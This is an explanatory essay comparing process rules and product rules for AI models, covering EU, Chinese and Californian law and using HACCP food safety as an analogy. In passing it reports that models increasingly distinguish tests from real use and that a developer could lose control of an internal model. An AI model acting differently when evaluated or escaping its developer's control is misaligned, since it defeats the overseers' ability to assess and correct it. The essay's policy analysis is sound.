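# Regulating how an AI model was made versus what the finished model does

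## Two kinds of rule: how a model was made and what it does

A government can regulate AI models through process rules or product rules. A process rule is a legal requirement about how a developer makes a model, such as which data it may use or what it must record. A product rule is a legal requirement about what the finished model does or can do, however it was made. For example, a requirement that developers keep a list of the sources of their training data is a process rule. A ban on chatbots that give working instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who asks is a product rule. A regulator can test whether a chatbot breaches that ban without knowing anything about its training data.

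A government can enforce either kind of rule against a domestic developer, because it can demand the company's files, question its engineers or send an inspector. A foreign model arrives finished, while the data, computers and people behind it remain under another country's law. Much of the difficulty of regulating foreign models arises because the importing country can test the finished model but did not see how it was made.

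### How a developer makes a model

The core of a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. The model makes an attempt, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages, though these overlap in practice and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

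Developers first gather text, images and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some unwanted material, which can include private information, copyrighted works and dangerous technical knowledge. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and in doing so picks up the structure of language and a broad stock of facts. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

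Fine-tuning makes the base model more useful. Developers train it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, such as good answers to questions or, for a medical product, a large collection of X-ray images. Some of the examples may come from another model. This is called distillation, and researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. In reinforcement learning, which developers often use after fine-tuning or in alternation with it, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones and penalized for bad ones. People may judge the answers, or a program may check them where the task has a right answer, as in mathematics and coding. Much of a model's manner, including its tendency to refuse some requests, comes from these later stages.

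Developers can then publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run the model (an open-weight model), or keep the weights on their own servers and sell API access, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. They usually build a larger system around the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several of OpenAI's models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Someone who downloads a model receives a file of numbers and perhaps a document describing it, but not the training data.

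### Methods, outcomes and management

Some rules are neither process rules nor product rules. A law can oblige a company to look for the ways its model might cause harm and to write a plan for dealing with them, while it leaves the choice of data and the behaviour of the model to the company. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe a risk management system of this sort as an organisational practice that runs through the whole design and development of a product. In 2025 twelve AI companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their more capable models, largely of their own accord. Legal scholars speak of management-based regulation. (A few say "process-based", which is confusing, since a management rule concerns the running of the company and can leave the training of the model entirely alone.)

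Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, worked out when a regulator should prescribe methods, outcomes or management. They split a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. A method rule, which they call technology-based, applies to acting and specifies equipment the firm must use or steps it must follow. An outcome rule, which they call performance-based, sets a level that the output must reach and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A management rule applies to planning.

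A regulator who wants to reach a given goal at the lowest total cost must count both the firms' costs of compliance and the government's costs of research, monitoring and enforcement. If these government activities cost nothing, the choice of rule would not matter, because a perfectly informed government could get the same result from an infinitely detailed method rule or from exactly the right tax on every bad outcome. The choice therefore depends on which information is expensive for the government to get.

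An outcome rule needs an outcome that the government can measure, or a stand-in that tracks it closely. Where either exists, outcome rules generally cost less than method rules, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. The stand-in may be an input. For example, regulators can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without measuring them at the chimney. EU law similarly uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that a model above 10^25 operations attracts extra duties. How closely compute tracks danger is much less settled than how closely fuel tracks carbon dioxide.

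A method rule requires agreement on which methods work. A regulator can hope for that when firms operate in much the same way and their technology is stable. When firms differ, or change their methods every year, one prescribed method will be wasteful for some and too weak for others.

Management rules suit cases where the government can neither measure the outcome nor settle on a method. One of Coglianese and Lazer's examples is chemical safety. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States required firms that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each of their operations, write procedures to prevent it and undergo an audit every three years. The rule covered oil companies, drug makers and sewage works, and no single method would have suited them all. Another of their examples, a Massachusetts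 law, shows the weakness of this approach. It requires firms to plan how to use less of certain toxic substances, but does not require them to carry out the plans. Coglianese and Lazer accept that firms will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public goal if the regulator cannot get them to take that goal seriously.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes Not Guardrails*, argue that AI calls for management rules. A leash gives a dog room to move while a person holds the other end, whereas a guardrail fixes the route in advance. Evidence that AI's effects are hard to measure supports their argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk, and that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the difficulty to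 the technology itself. An engineer can check the parts of an engine one by one, but a machine-learning system is more like a human body, and only extensive testing gives much idea of how it will behave. The methods used to improve models have also changed. Up to 2024 most progress came from larger models and more data, but during 2025 it came increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a method rule that concentrated on pretraining would have quickly become outdated.

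The person who should be controlling an imported model is in another country, so a regulator can observe neither the model's training nor the foreign company's managers at work.

Coglianese and Lazer's categories also don't exactly match process and product rules. They count a required design feature, such as a seat belt, as a method rule, although anyone can check for it on the finished car. A compulsory content filter would be the AI equivalent. And by "outputs" they mean everything a firm gives off, so a steel mill's outputs include its smoke as well as its steel. A regulator who wants to limit the smoke has to measure it at the mill, because the steel carries no trace of it. Part of the argument over AI training data is likewise about harm done during production. An author whose book a company copied without payment has a complaint about the copying, whether or not the model ever repeats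 a line of the book.

### The same behaviour from different histories

Suppose two developers each build a chatbot. One pays to license every book and article it uses, while the other copies similar material from pirate sites. Both chatbots write competent letters, pass the same exams and refuse the same dangerous requests, so a product rule about any of those things would treat them alike. A process rule against unlicensed data would allow only the first, but an official who examined both models might be unable to tell which was which, because a model's history may not show in the finished product.

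The example is realistic, at least for small models. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public domain or openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, parliamentary debates and old books. They trained two models on it, each with 7 billion weights. The one trained on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) beat models trained on unlicensed text, with the same size and training budget, on more than half of the tests. It did well on coding and scholarly knowledge but worse on some tests of common sense, possibly because open collections contain few personal blogs and hobby sites. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. It is doubtful that there is enough openly licensed text for a training run of that length. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources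 up to 16 times to reach even two trillion tokens.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) offers a more controlled comparison, between models of 1.5 billion weights that differed only in their training data. One model's data included web pages whose owners had, by January 2025, told AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The other's excluded those pages, which left it with 8% less text. Over ten standard tests, the model with the disputed pages averaged 42.5 and the model without them 42.8. This difference is too fragile to support a conclusion, because it comes from a single test and the order reverses without that test. A model whose data also excluded 1,158 news publishers averaged 42.6.

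This is partly because other sites had reprinted New York Times articles, so the filtering only reduced the share of documents with a long passage matching the newspaper's text from 0.354% to 0.267%. Leaving out the disputed pages still had some effect on the model, which did worse on facts from tables and lists and on spotting falsified claims. In further experiments, medical publishers' pages made a noticeable difference, and respecting the opt-outs reduced how much copyrighted text a model memorised. Leaving out pages whose owners object is also a much weaker condition than having a licence for everything that remains. In extreme cases, different training data can produce identical weights.

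The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises a lawsuit in which authors challenged how Anthropic had made its Claude models. Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk and scanned them, and it had also downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. Some titles came by both routes, according to the *Order on Fair Use* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given any user infringing text. The court held that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use, a lawful exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The company's liability came from how it had acquired and kept the books, not from the model itself. Purchased and pirated copies of a book contain the same words, so Claude's output could not have settled whether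 the company had acquired its copies lawfully.

### What it means to import a model

A model can enter a country in three forms. In one, someone downloads the weights of a foreign open-weight model and runs it on a machine in the importing country. The developer then cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model behind an API, but the importing country can examine the weights for as long as it likes.

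People may instead use a foreign model through an API, so that only questions and answers cross the border. The developer keeps the weights and can update the model after release, so the results of a test in March may no longer apply in May.

A domestic company may build its own product on a foreign model. For example, a local software firm might use one in a tool for screening job applicants. Teichmann calls such a firm an integrator and distinguishes it from the provider that developed the model, a fine-tuner that trains it further and a deployer that uses the finished system at work. The government has full power over the integrator, but the integrator may know little about the model's origins. EU law requires the provider to pass information down the chain, but the quality of the provider's documents limits how well this works.

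An importing country may have four kinds of evidence about any of these. Outputs are what the model returns when someone uses it or runs an evaluation, which is a structured test of its capabilities, safeguards or behaviour. Weights let an examiner run the model without its surrounding filters, train it further to see what it can be made to do, and compare it with other models. Records are the developer's own documents, such as data inventories and training logs. In an inspection, someone independent visits the developer, talks to the staff and checks the records against the original files and machines.

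| Form of import | Outputs | Weights | Records | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Freely available | Available | What the developer publishes or agrees to supply | Needs cooperation from abroad |
| Foreign API | Available through the developer's servers | Only if the developer shares them | What the developer publishes or agrees to supply | Needs cooperation from abroad |
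| Domestic product on a foreign model | Available through the product | Only if the domestic firm holds them or the developer shares them | The domestic firm's own, plus whatever the developer passed on | Possible at the domestic firm, not at the developer |

Regulators can check compliance with product rules mainly from a model's outputs and weights, whereas process rules depend mostly on company records and inspections. A government cannot compel a company outside its jurisdiction to provide records or allow inspections, but it can make both a condition of entering its market. Developers have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, test and safeguard most advanced models. Some developers disclose more. Kandpal and colleagues published their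 data, code and intermediate versions of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can retrace their work.

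## What AI laws now require of training and of finished models

The European Union, China and California all have laws on how developers make AI models, and each uses more than one kind of rule. Their process rules mostly require developers to keep or publish records. Product rules with a pass mark are rarer, and the most detailed ones are Chinese. Many of the newest duties concern the developer's staff, plans and reports. These can be called "organisation rules", since they cover matters such as whistleblower protection as well as management.

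### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, separately from AI systems built for particular uses. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model (usually its developer) has four main duties. It must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

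Annex XI of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the model's architecture, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from, how the provider obtained and filtered it, and how much computing power and energy the training took. These are process rules, but they don't forbid any source of data or method of training. A provider who trained a model carelessly and described the training truthfully would comply with them.

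The copyright duty is harder to classify. Formally it is an organisation rule, since the provider must have a policy. But the policy must identify and respect copyright owners' refusals to let their works be mined, so the duty is meant to keep certain material out of training. The law firm Steptoe (2024) notes that the duty applies to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

The public summary follows a template that the European Commission issued in 2025. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains from which they collected text, with a lower requirement for small companies. They don't have to list individual works. An author can learn from the summary that a provider collected pages from a certain bookseller or news site, but usually not whether a particular article was among them.

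Providers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. As a result, the foreign models that are easiest for an importing country to obtain may come with the fewest records.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that its capabilities are great enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider may exceed this threshold, but must then notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also lists duties to evaluate the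 model, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. The evaluation duty concerns the finished model, but the Act sets no score that the model must reach. It is an organisation rule because it requires the provider to run tests and act on the results.

The threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update it. The Commission can do so without a new law and describes the threshold as under review.

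Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Some of the code's rules cover only how a company is organised. One commitment, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires a company to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An official could confirm that a company had filled all these posts without learning anything about its training data.

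The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to correct a problem or, in the extreme case, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk.

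*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what access the Commission's evaluators can have. They may ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. If the matter is urgent and there is initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before a full investigation. These powers are strongest for the finished model. The regulation's list of kinds of access is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention training data or training logs, so evidence about those will probably come mainly from documents the provider wrote.

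The office has started to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and came a few weeks after security incidents at several large AI developers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had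 not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. Christoph doubts that the office has enough people, since the unit that oversees the riskiest models is small and few outside experts are qualified to test them.

The clearest product rule in EU law is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems of any kind that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The amendments that introduced this ban also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

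### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate both how models are trained and what they generate. Companies that offer these services to the public must train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent to use personal information. They must also prevent the service from generating prohibited content. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a draft standard that turned these general duties into practical requirements. The final version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

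The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination, breaches of copyright and, for services such as medical advice, gross inaccuracy. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. After collection, it must sample the data again, apply the same limit, and then filter all of its training data. At least 90% of the finished model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks.

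An appendix, which is for reference, explains how an assessor can check these requirements and adds stricter figures for the filtered data.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
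| Outputs, read by people | Answers to 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Outputs, checked by software | Answers to 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Without the requirement in the last row, a model could pass by refusing every question. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot simply train it to avoid these subjects. The pass rates for data and outputs are not comparable, because an assessor samples the data at random from the whole collection, while the test questions come from a bank designed to cover every risk.

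Random samples of this size are good at measuring common problems but much worse at finding rare ones. If 5% of a developer's filtered text were unacceptable, it would pass a check of 4,000 items less than 1% of the time. The standard also forbids companies to collect web pages whose owners have disallowed crawlers, but the assessor checks a sample of only 100 items for such pages. A developer who had taken 1% of its web data from forbidden pages would pass that check more than a third of the time. The assessor checks 4,000 items for personal information, and every item that contains any must have the person's consent or another legal basis. Few large collections of web text would be likely to pass that test if an assessor applied it strictly.

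Other process rules require a company to record when and where it collected each item, refuse commercial data whose seller cannot account for its source, and have someone other than the labeler review each label. To check most of these rules, an assessor must read the company's files. The output tests need only the model, but the 90% rate applies to its answers before any filtering. A foreign regulator who tested a Chinese model through an API would normally see the filtered answers.

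It is uncertain how far the figures bind companies. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes it as a recommended standard, which is formally weaker than a mandatory one. But the standard is meant to support the registration of services that can influence public opinion, so a company that wants to register has a strong reason to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions whether anyone can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

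### The United States

California has a set of organisation rules and one process rule, AB 2013, a 2024 law that has applied since January 2026. Anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop it, if the system came out in 2022 or later. The law lists twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected it. Like the EU's summary, California's covers datasets rather than individual works.

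In December 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, which the state would in effect take without compensation, and that requiring it to publish violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute shows why the level of detail in a summary matters. A summary that mentions only "publicly available web data" reveals nothing to competitors, but it gives an author or a regulator almost nothing to check.

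SB 53, which has also applied since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. These are all organisation rules. SB 53 doesn't restrict training data or set a test that models must pass, but a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking a commitment in its own plan.

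At the federal level, the White House has relied on voluntary promises. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. It is therefore still unclear what auditors will be able to examine, and since all six companies are American, the arrangement does not cover imported models.

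| Source of the duty | What it requires | Kind | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | Process | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Public summary of training content | Process | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Copyright policy | Organisation, with a process aim | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Organisation | August 2025 |
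| EU AI Act | No systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | Product | December 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Lawful training data; no prohibited content in outputs | Process and product | August 2023 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended) | Limits on unacceptable training data; collection records | Process | November 2025 |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended) | Pass rates for outputs and refusals | Product | November 2025 |
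| California AB 2013 | Public summary of training data | Process | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Risk plans, reports on models and incidents, whistleblower protection | Organisation | January 2026 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Organisation | Deadline 31 December 2026 |

The AI Office could not enforce the EU duties that date from August 2025 until August 2026.

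### Regulating the company or the model

Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that this is the wrong starting point. Its example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, on the assumption that the next generation of powerful models would need that much. OpenAI released o1 in the month of the veto, and it improved its answers by computing for longer when used. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. As computing becomes cheaper, more ordinary models can also pass a fixed threshold, which leaves regulators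 less attention for the most dangerous ones. Regulators would also have to decide which operations count towards the total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers as companies. A company might be covered if its annual spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. Only five to ten American companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, so the regulator would have few to oversee. The rules could also cover dangers that no examination of a model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or the theft of a valuable algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules about models but give them less weight. Their main reason is that nobody yet understands the risks well, and a regulator who follows everything a company does will learn more than one who waits for its next model to reach a regulatory threshold.

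SB 53 goes part of the way towards this by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. But money is also only a proxy, since a company with a modest budget could use distillation to build a capable model and stay below any spending limit. The proposal is also harder to apply to imported models, because the managers are abroad, and a developer's good management after release doesn't help people who download open weights. Even for domestic companies, much depends on managers taking the public goal seriously, as Coglianese and Lazer warned about management rules.

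Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also favours rules for developers, but for a different reason. Product regulation addresses one harm at a time, whereas a general-purpose model's benefits and harms are hard to separate. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal. If each interest group obtains a restriction for the harm it cares about, the restrictions add up without anyone weighing them against the benefits lost to everyone else. Leicht also argues that product rules miss some of the worst dangers. A developer can lose control of a model that it uses only internally. Other harms build up from many products, none of which looks dangerous alone, as may have happened with smartphones and teenagers' mental health. As AI agents act more independently, their actions also become harder to trace to a decision by a developer or user.

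Leicht would direct policy at the inputs to AI instead, and accepts that this means tolerating some scams, job losses and crimes that regulators could have prevented. Leicht's categories are broader than process rules and product rules. "Product regulation" includes liability for damage and separate rules for each sector, and the inputs include companies and the control of computing power. The argument therefore supports organisation rules much more than rules about training data or methods. Leicht's strongest point is about models that never leave the company, because a test at the border or in a shop cannot reach them. The argument about trade-offs is less convincing. China's limit on unnecessary refusals shows that a product rule can penalise a model for being too cautious as well as for being dangerous, even if a 5% limit is a crude way to balance the two.

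### The case for product rules

The public cares mainly about what models do to people. If a government wants to prevent chatbots from explaining how to make a nerve agent, one developer might remove chemistry papers from the training data, another might train the model to refuse, and a third might filter its answers. A product rule allows all three. A process rule requiring developers to remove chemistry papers would burden those with a better solution, and would still allow a model that had learned the same facts from other sources.

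Product rules also tend to go out of date more slowly. When o1 changed how developers improved performance, a threshold based on training compute became less useful, but a ban on dangerous instructions applied to o1 as it had to earlier models. Product rules are easier to apply equally to domestic and foreign developers, because a regulator can give their models the same test without trusting a foreign company's account of its conduct or asking for its trade secrets.

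This case is persuasive where the harm appears in the outputs and a test can measure it reliably. It does not address authors' objections to the copying itself. It is also weaker for the most serious risks, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that tests before release do not reliably predict them.

Regulators also choose how specific to make a rule. Schuett and colleagues contrast principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with detailed rules, such as a duty to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first example concerns the finished system and the second its training, but rules about either can be vague or exact. China's 5% limit for a data source is an exact rule about training, while the EU requires a copyright policy but leaves nearly everything else to the provider. Detailed rules give companies certainty and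 are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but enforcing them costs more.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, build their own expertise, and make the rules more specific as knowledge improves. They assume, among other things, that developers know best how to improve safety practices, that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed instructions. The last assumption is doubtful for a model trained abroad. A regulator who cannot watch how a developer applies a principle has more reason to prefer an exact rule that an outsider can check.

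### Whether a developer can list the copyrighted works it used

AB 412, a California bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would go further than AB 2013. It would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they know they used in training, and to answer copyright owners who ask about their own works. The Assembly passed the bill that year, and the Senate postponed its decision until 2026.

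Opponents, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that nobody can compile such a list. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text or takes a photograph, so there is no complete register of protected works. The US Copyright Office registers many of them, but a developer cannot simply match its records against billions of web pages. A single page may contain an article, a photograph and fifty comments, each with a different owner. Opponents argued that large companies might be able to pay for the attempt but small ones could not.

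Reprinted New York Times articles survived Fan and colleagues' filtering, which supports part of this objection. Even a developer that had recorded every web address it visited would not have known whose articles it held.

Supporters replied that the bill required developers to disclose only the works they knew about, not a complete list, and that an owner who made a request would identify the work. A developer can't practically name the owner of every passage in a dataset, but it can easily search the dataset for a given novel if it has kept the data. But a company that must disclose only the works it knows about has a reason not to find out what its data contains, and one that deletes the data after training may have nothing left to search. A duty to keep collection records, like the one in China's standard, would solve part of this problem without requiring anyone to work out who owns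 each work.

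## Testing the finished product: food and AI models

A government that cannot see how a foreign developer trained a model can still test the finished model. Food companies once relied mainly on testing their finished products. They moved away from this because a clean result showed little about the food they had not tested, and AI testers face a similar problem.

### Why the space programme stopped relying on tests

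In 1959 the Pillsbury Company, an American food manufacturer, began developing food for space flight with NASA and the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts. A sick astronaut could have endangered a mission, so Paul Lachance of NASA set strict limits on bacteria. Dowdy's *From Mercury to the ISS* lists the 1971 requirements, which included no salmonella in a 10-gram sample and fewer than 10,000 live bacteria per gram.

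A laboratory tests food for salmonella by trying to grow the bacteria from a sample, which nobody can then eat. In the early days of the Gemini flights, Lachance's team tested finished food thoroughly and destroyed batch after batch when they found irregularities, according to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*. Manufacturers had to test so much of a batch to be confident in it that little remained for the astronauts, according to Stier and Sperber's *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (2009).

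The group found a better method in engineering. Arms makers had apparently been the first to look for the critical points in production where a shell could go wrong. Testing a shell properly uses it up, as it does a meal. From 1963 the Apollo programme required its contractors to find and control every point where a critical system might fail, and it counted food as critical. Lachance and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at Pillsbury, therefore looked for the steps where a hazard could enter the food, worked out how to prevent or remove it there, and measured those steps often. NASA also made them keep detailed records. Their method became hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP.

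Pillsbury adopted HACCP for its ordinary products after glass turned up in its farina, a cereal that many parents fed to babies. In 1971 two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food in the United States, asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. Rules for canned food followed in 1973. Meat, poultry, seafood and juice came under HACCP rules only after a 1993 *E. coli* outbreak, and the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 extended similar duties to most other food the FDA regulates.

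### A HACCP plan for cranberry sauce

NASA gives Ocean Spray's cranberry sauce as an example. The company's control points include the area where it washes the berries, filters and metal detectors, pasteurisation, and checks on acidity. HACCP now has seven principles, and a simplified plan for the pasteurisation step, with invented details, might apply them like this:

1. The company analyses the hazards. Fresh berries can carry harmful bacteria from the field.
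2. It identifies the critical control points, where it can prevent or remove a hazard. Heating is one, because it kills bacteria and no later step does.
3. It sets a critical limit, such as a minimum temperature that the sauce must hold for a minimum time.
4. It monitors the limit with a thermometer that takes a reading every few seconds.
5. It decides in advance what to do if the temperature falls too low. Workers might set aside every jar filled since the last good reading and heat the sauce again.
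6. It verifies that the system works, for example by checking the thermometer against a second one and sending some jars to a laboratory.
7. It keeps records of all this.

The temperature record covers every jar that went through the heater, not just the ones opened for laboratory testing. It is evidence of safety because scientists have separately established how much heat kills the bacteria. US juice rules, for instance, require a treatment that reduces the most resistant dangerous germ 100,000-fold, a reduction no maker could confirm by sampling bottles.

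Product tests are still useful under HACCP because they verify that the preventive measures work as intended (*Role of Hazard Assessments in Driving Risk Based Testing*, 2025). If the laboratory finds bacteria in the cranberry sauce, the company learns that something is wrong with its heating, its plan or its records. The metal detector is an exception to the general distrust of product tests because it can check every jar without spoiling any. A manufacturer can therefore rely on it much more heavily than on a salmonella test.

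HACCP also lets inspectors read months of a plant's measurements. Before it, American plants did not have to keep safety records, and inspectors saw only what was happening on the day of their visit.

In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, HACCP is mainly a management rule, because the law requires a plan and each company writes its own. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants and has a separate plan for each. But each plan contains exact limits for the production process, and an inspector can check whether the plant kept to them.

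Process control works only where people understand the process well enough to know which steps matter. Stier and Sperber point out that farms have no step that kills germs the way pasteurisation does in a factory, so HACCP cannot make raw vegetables free of germs. They also attribute most of the remaining failures in processed food to poor cleaning and badly designed equipment, whereas HACCP plans are written on the assumption that both are already adequate. AI training is more like the farm, because nobody can yet specify a level of data filtering or refusal training that makes the finished model safe.

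The evidence that HACCP reduces illness is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Jenny Scott, an FDA adviser whom NASA interviewed, said its effect was hard to measure because health officials had become better at detecting outbreaks at the same time. *Food Safety* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, found that the FDA still had no process for assessing the results of the nine main rules it wrote under the 2011 law. The case for HACCP is based more on the logic of sampling and on manufacturers' experience than on illness figures.

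### Making importers check production abroad

American officials at a port cannot check temperatures in a foreign factory. In 1998, GAO's *Food Safety* called port inspection ineffective, partly because it does not establish that a company produced food under controlled conditions. Port inspection also covered less than 2% of foreign shipments at the time, and it cannot detect some organisms, such as the parasite cyclospora. By 2016, the FDA was physically examining only about 1% of imported food each year, according to GAO.

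The 2011 law therefore put a duty on the importer. Under the foreign supplier verification rule, as FDA's *Data Dashboard* summarises it, importers must verify, through checks in proportion to the risk, that their suppliers meet US standards. An importer has to consider the hazards in the food and the supplier's record, and may then send an auditor to the plant, test samples or review the supplier's safety records. For the most serious hazards, the usual check is a yearly on-site audit. The government thus applies a rule about foreign production through a company it can punish at home. The foreign supplier has a reason to cooperate because it wants to keep its customer.

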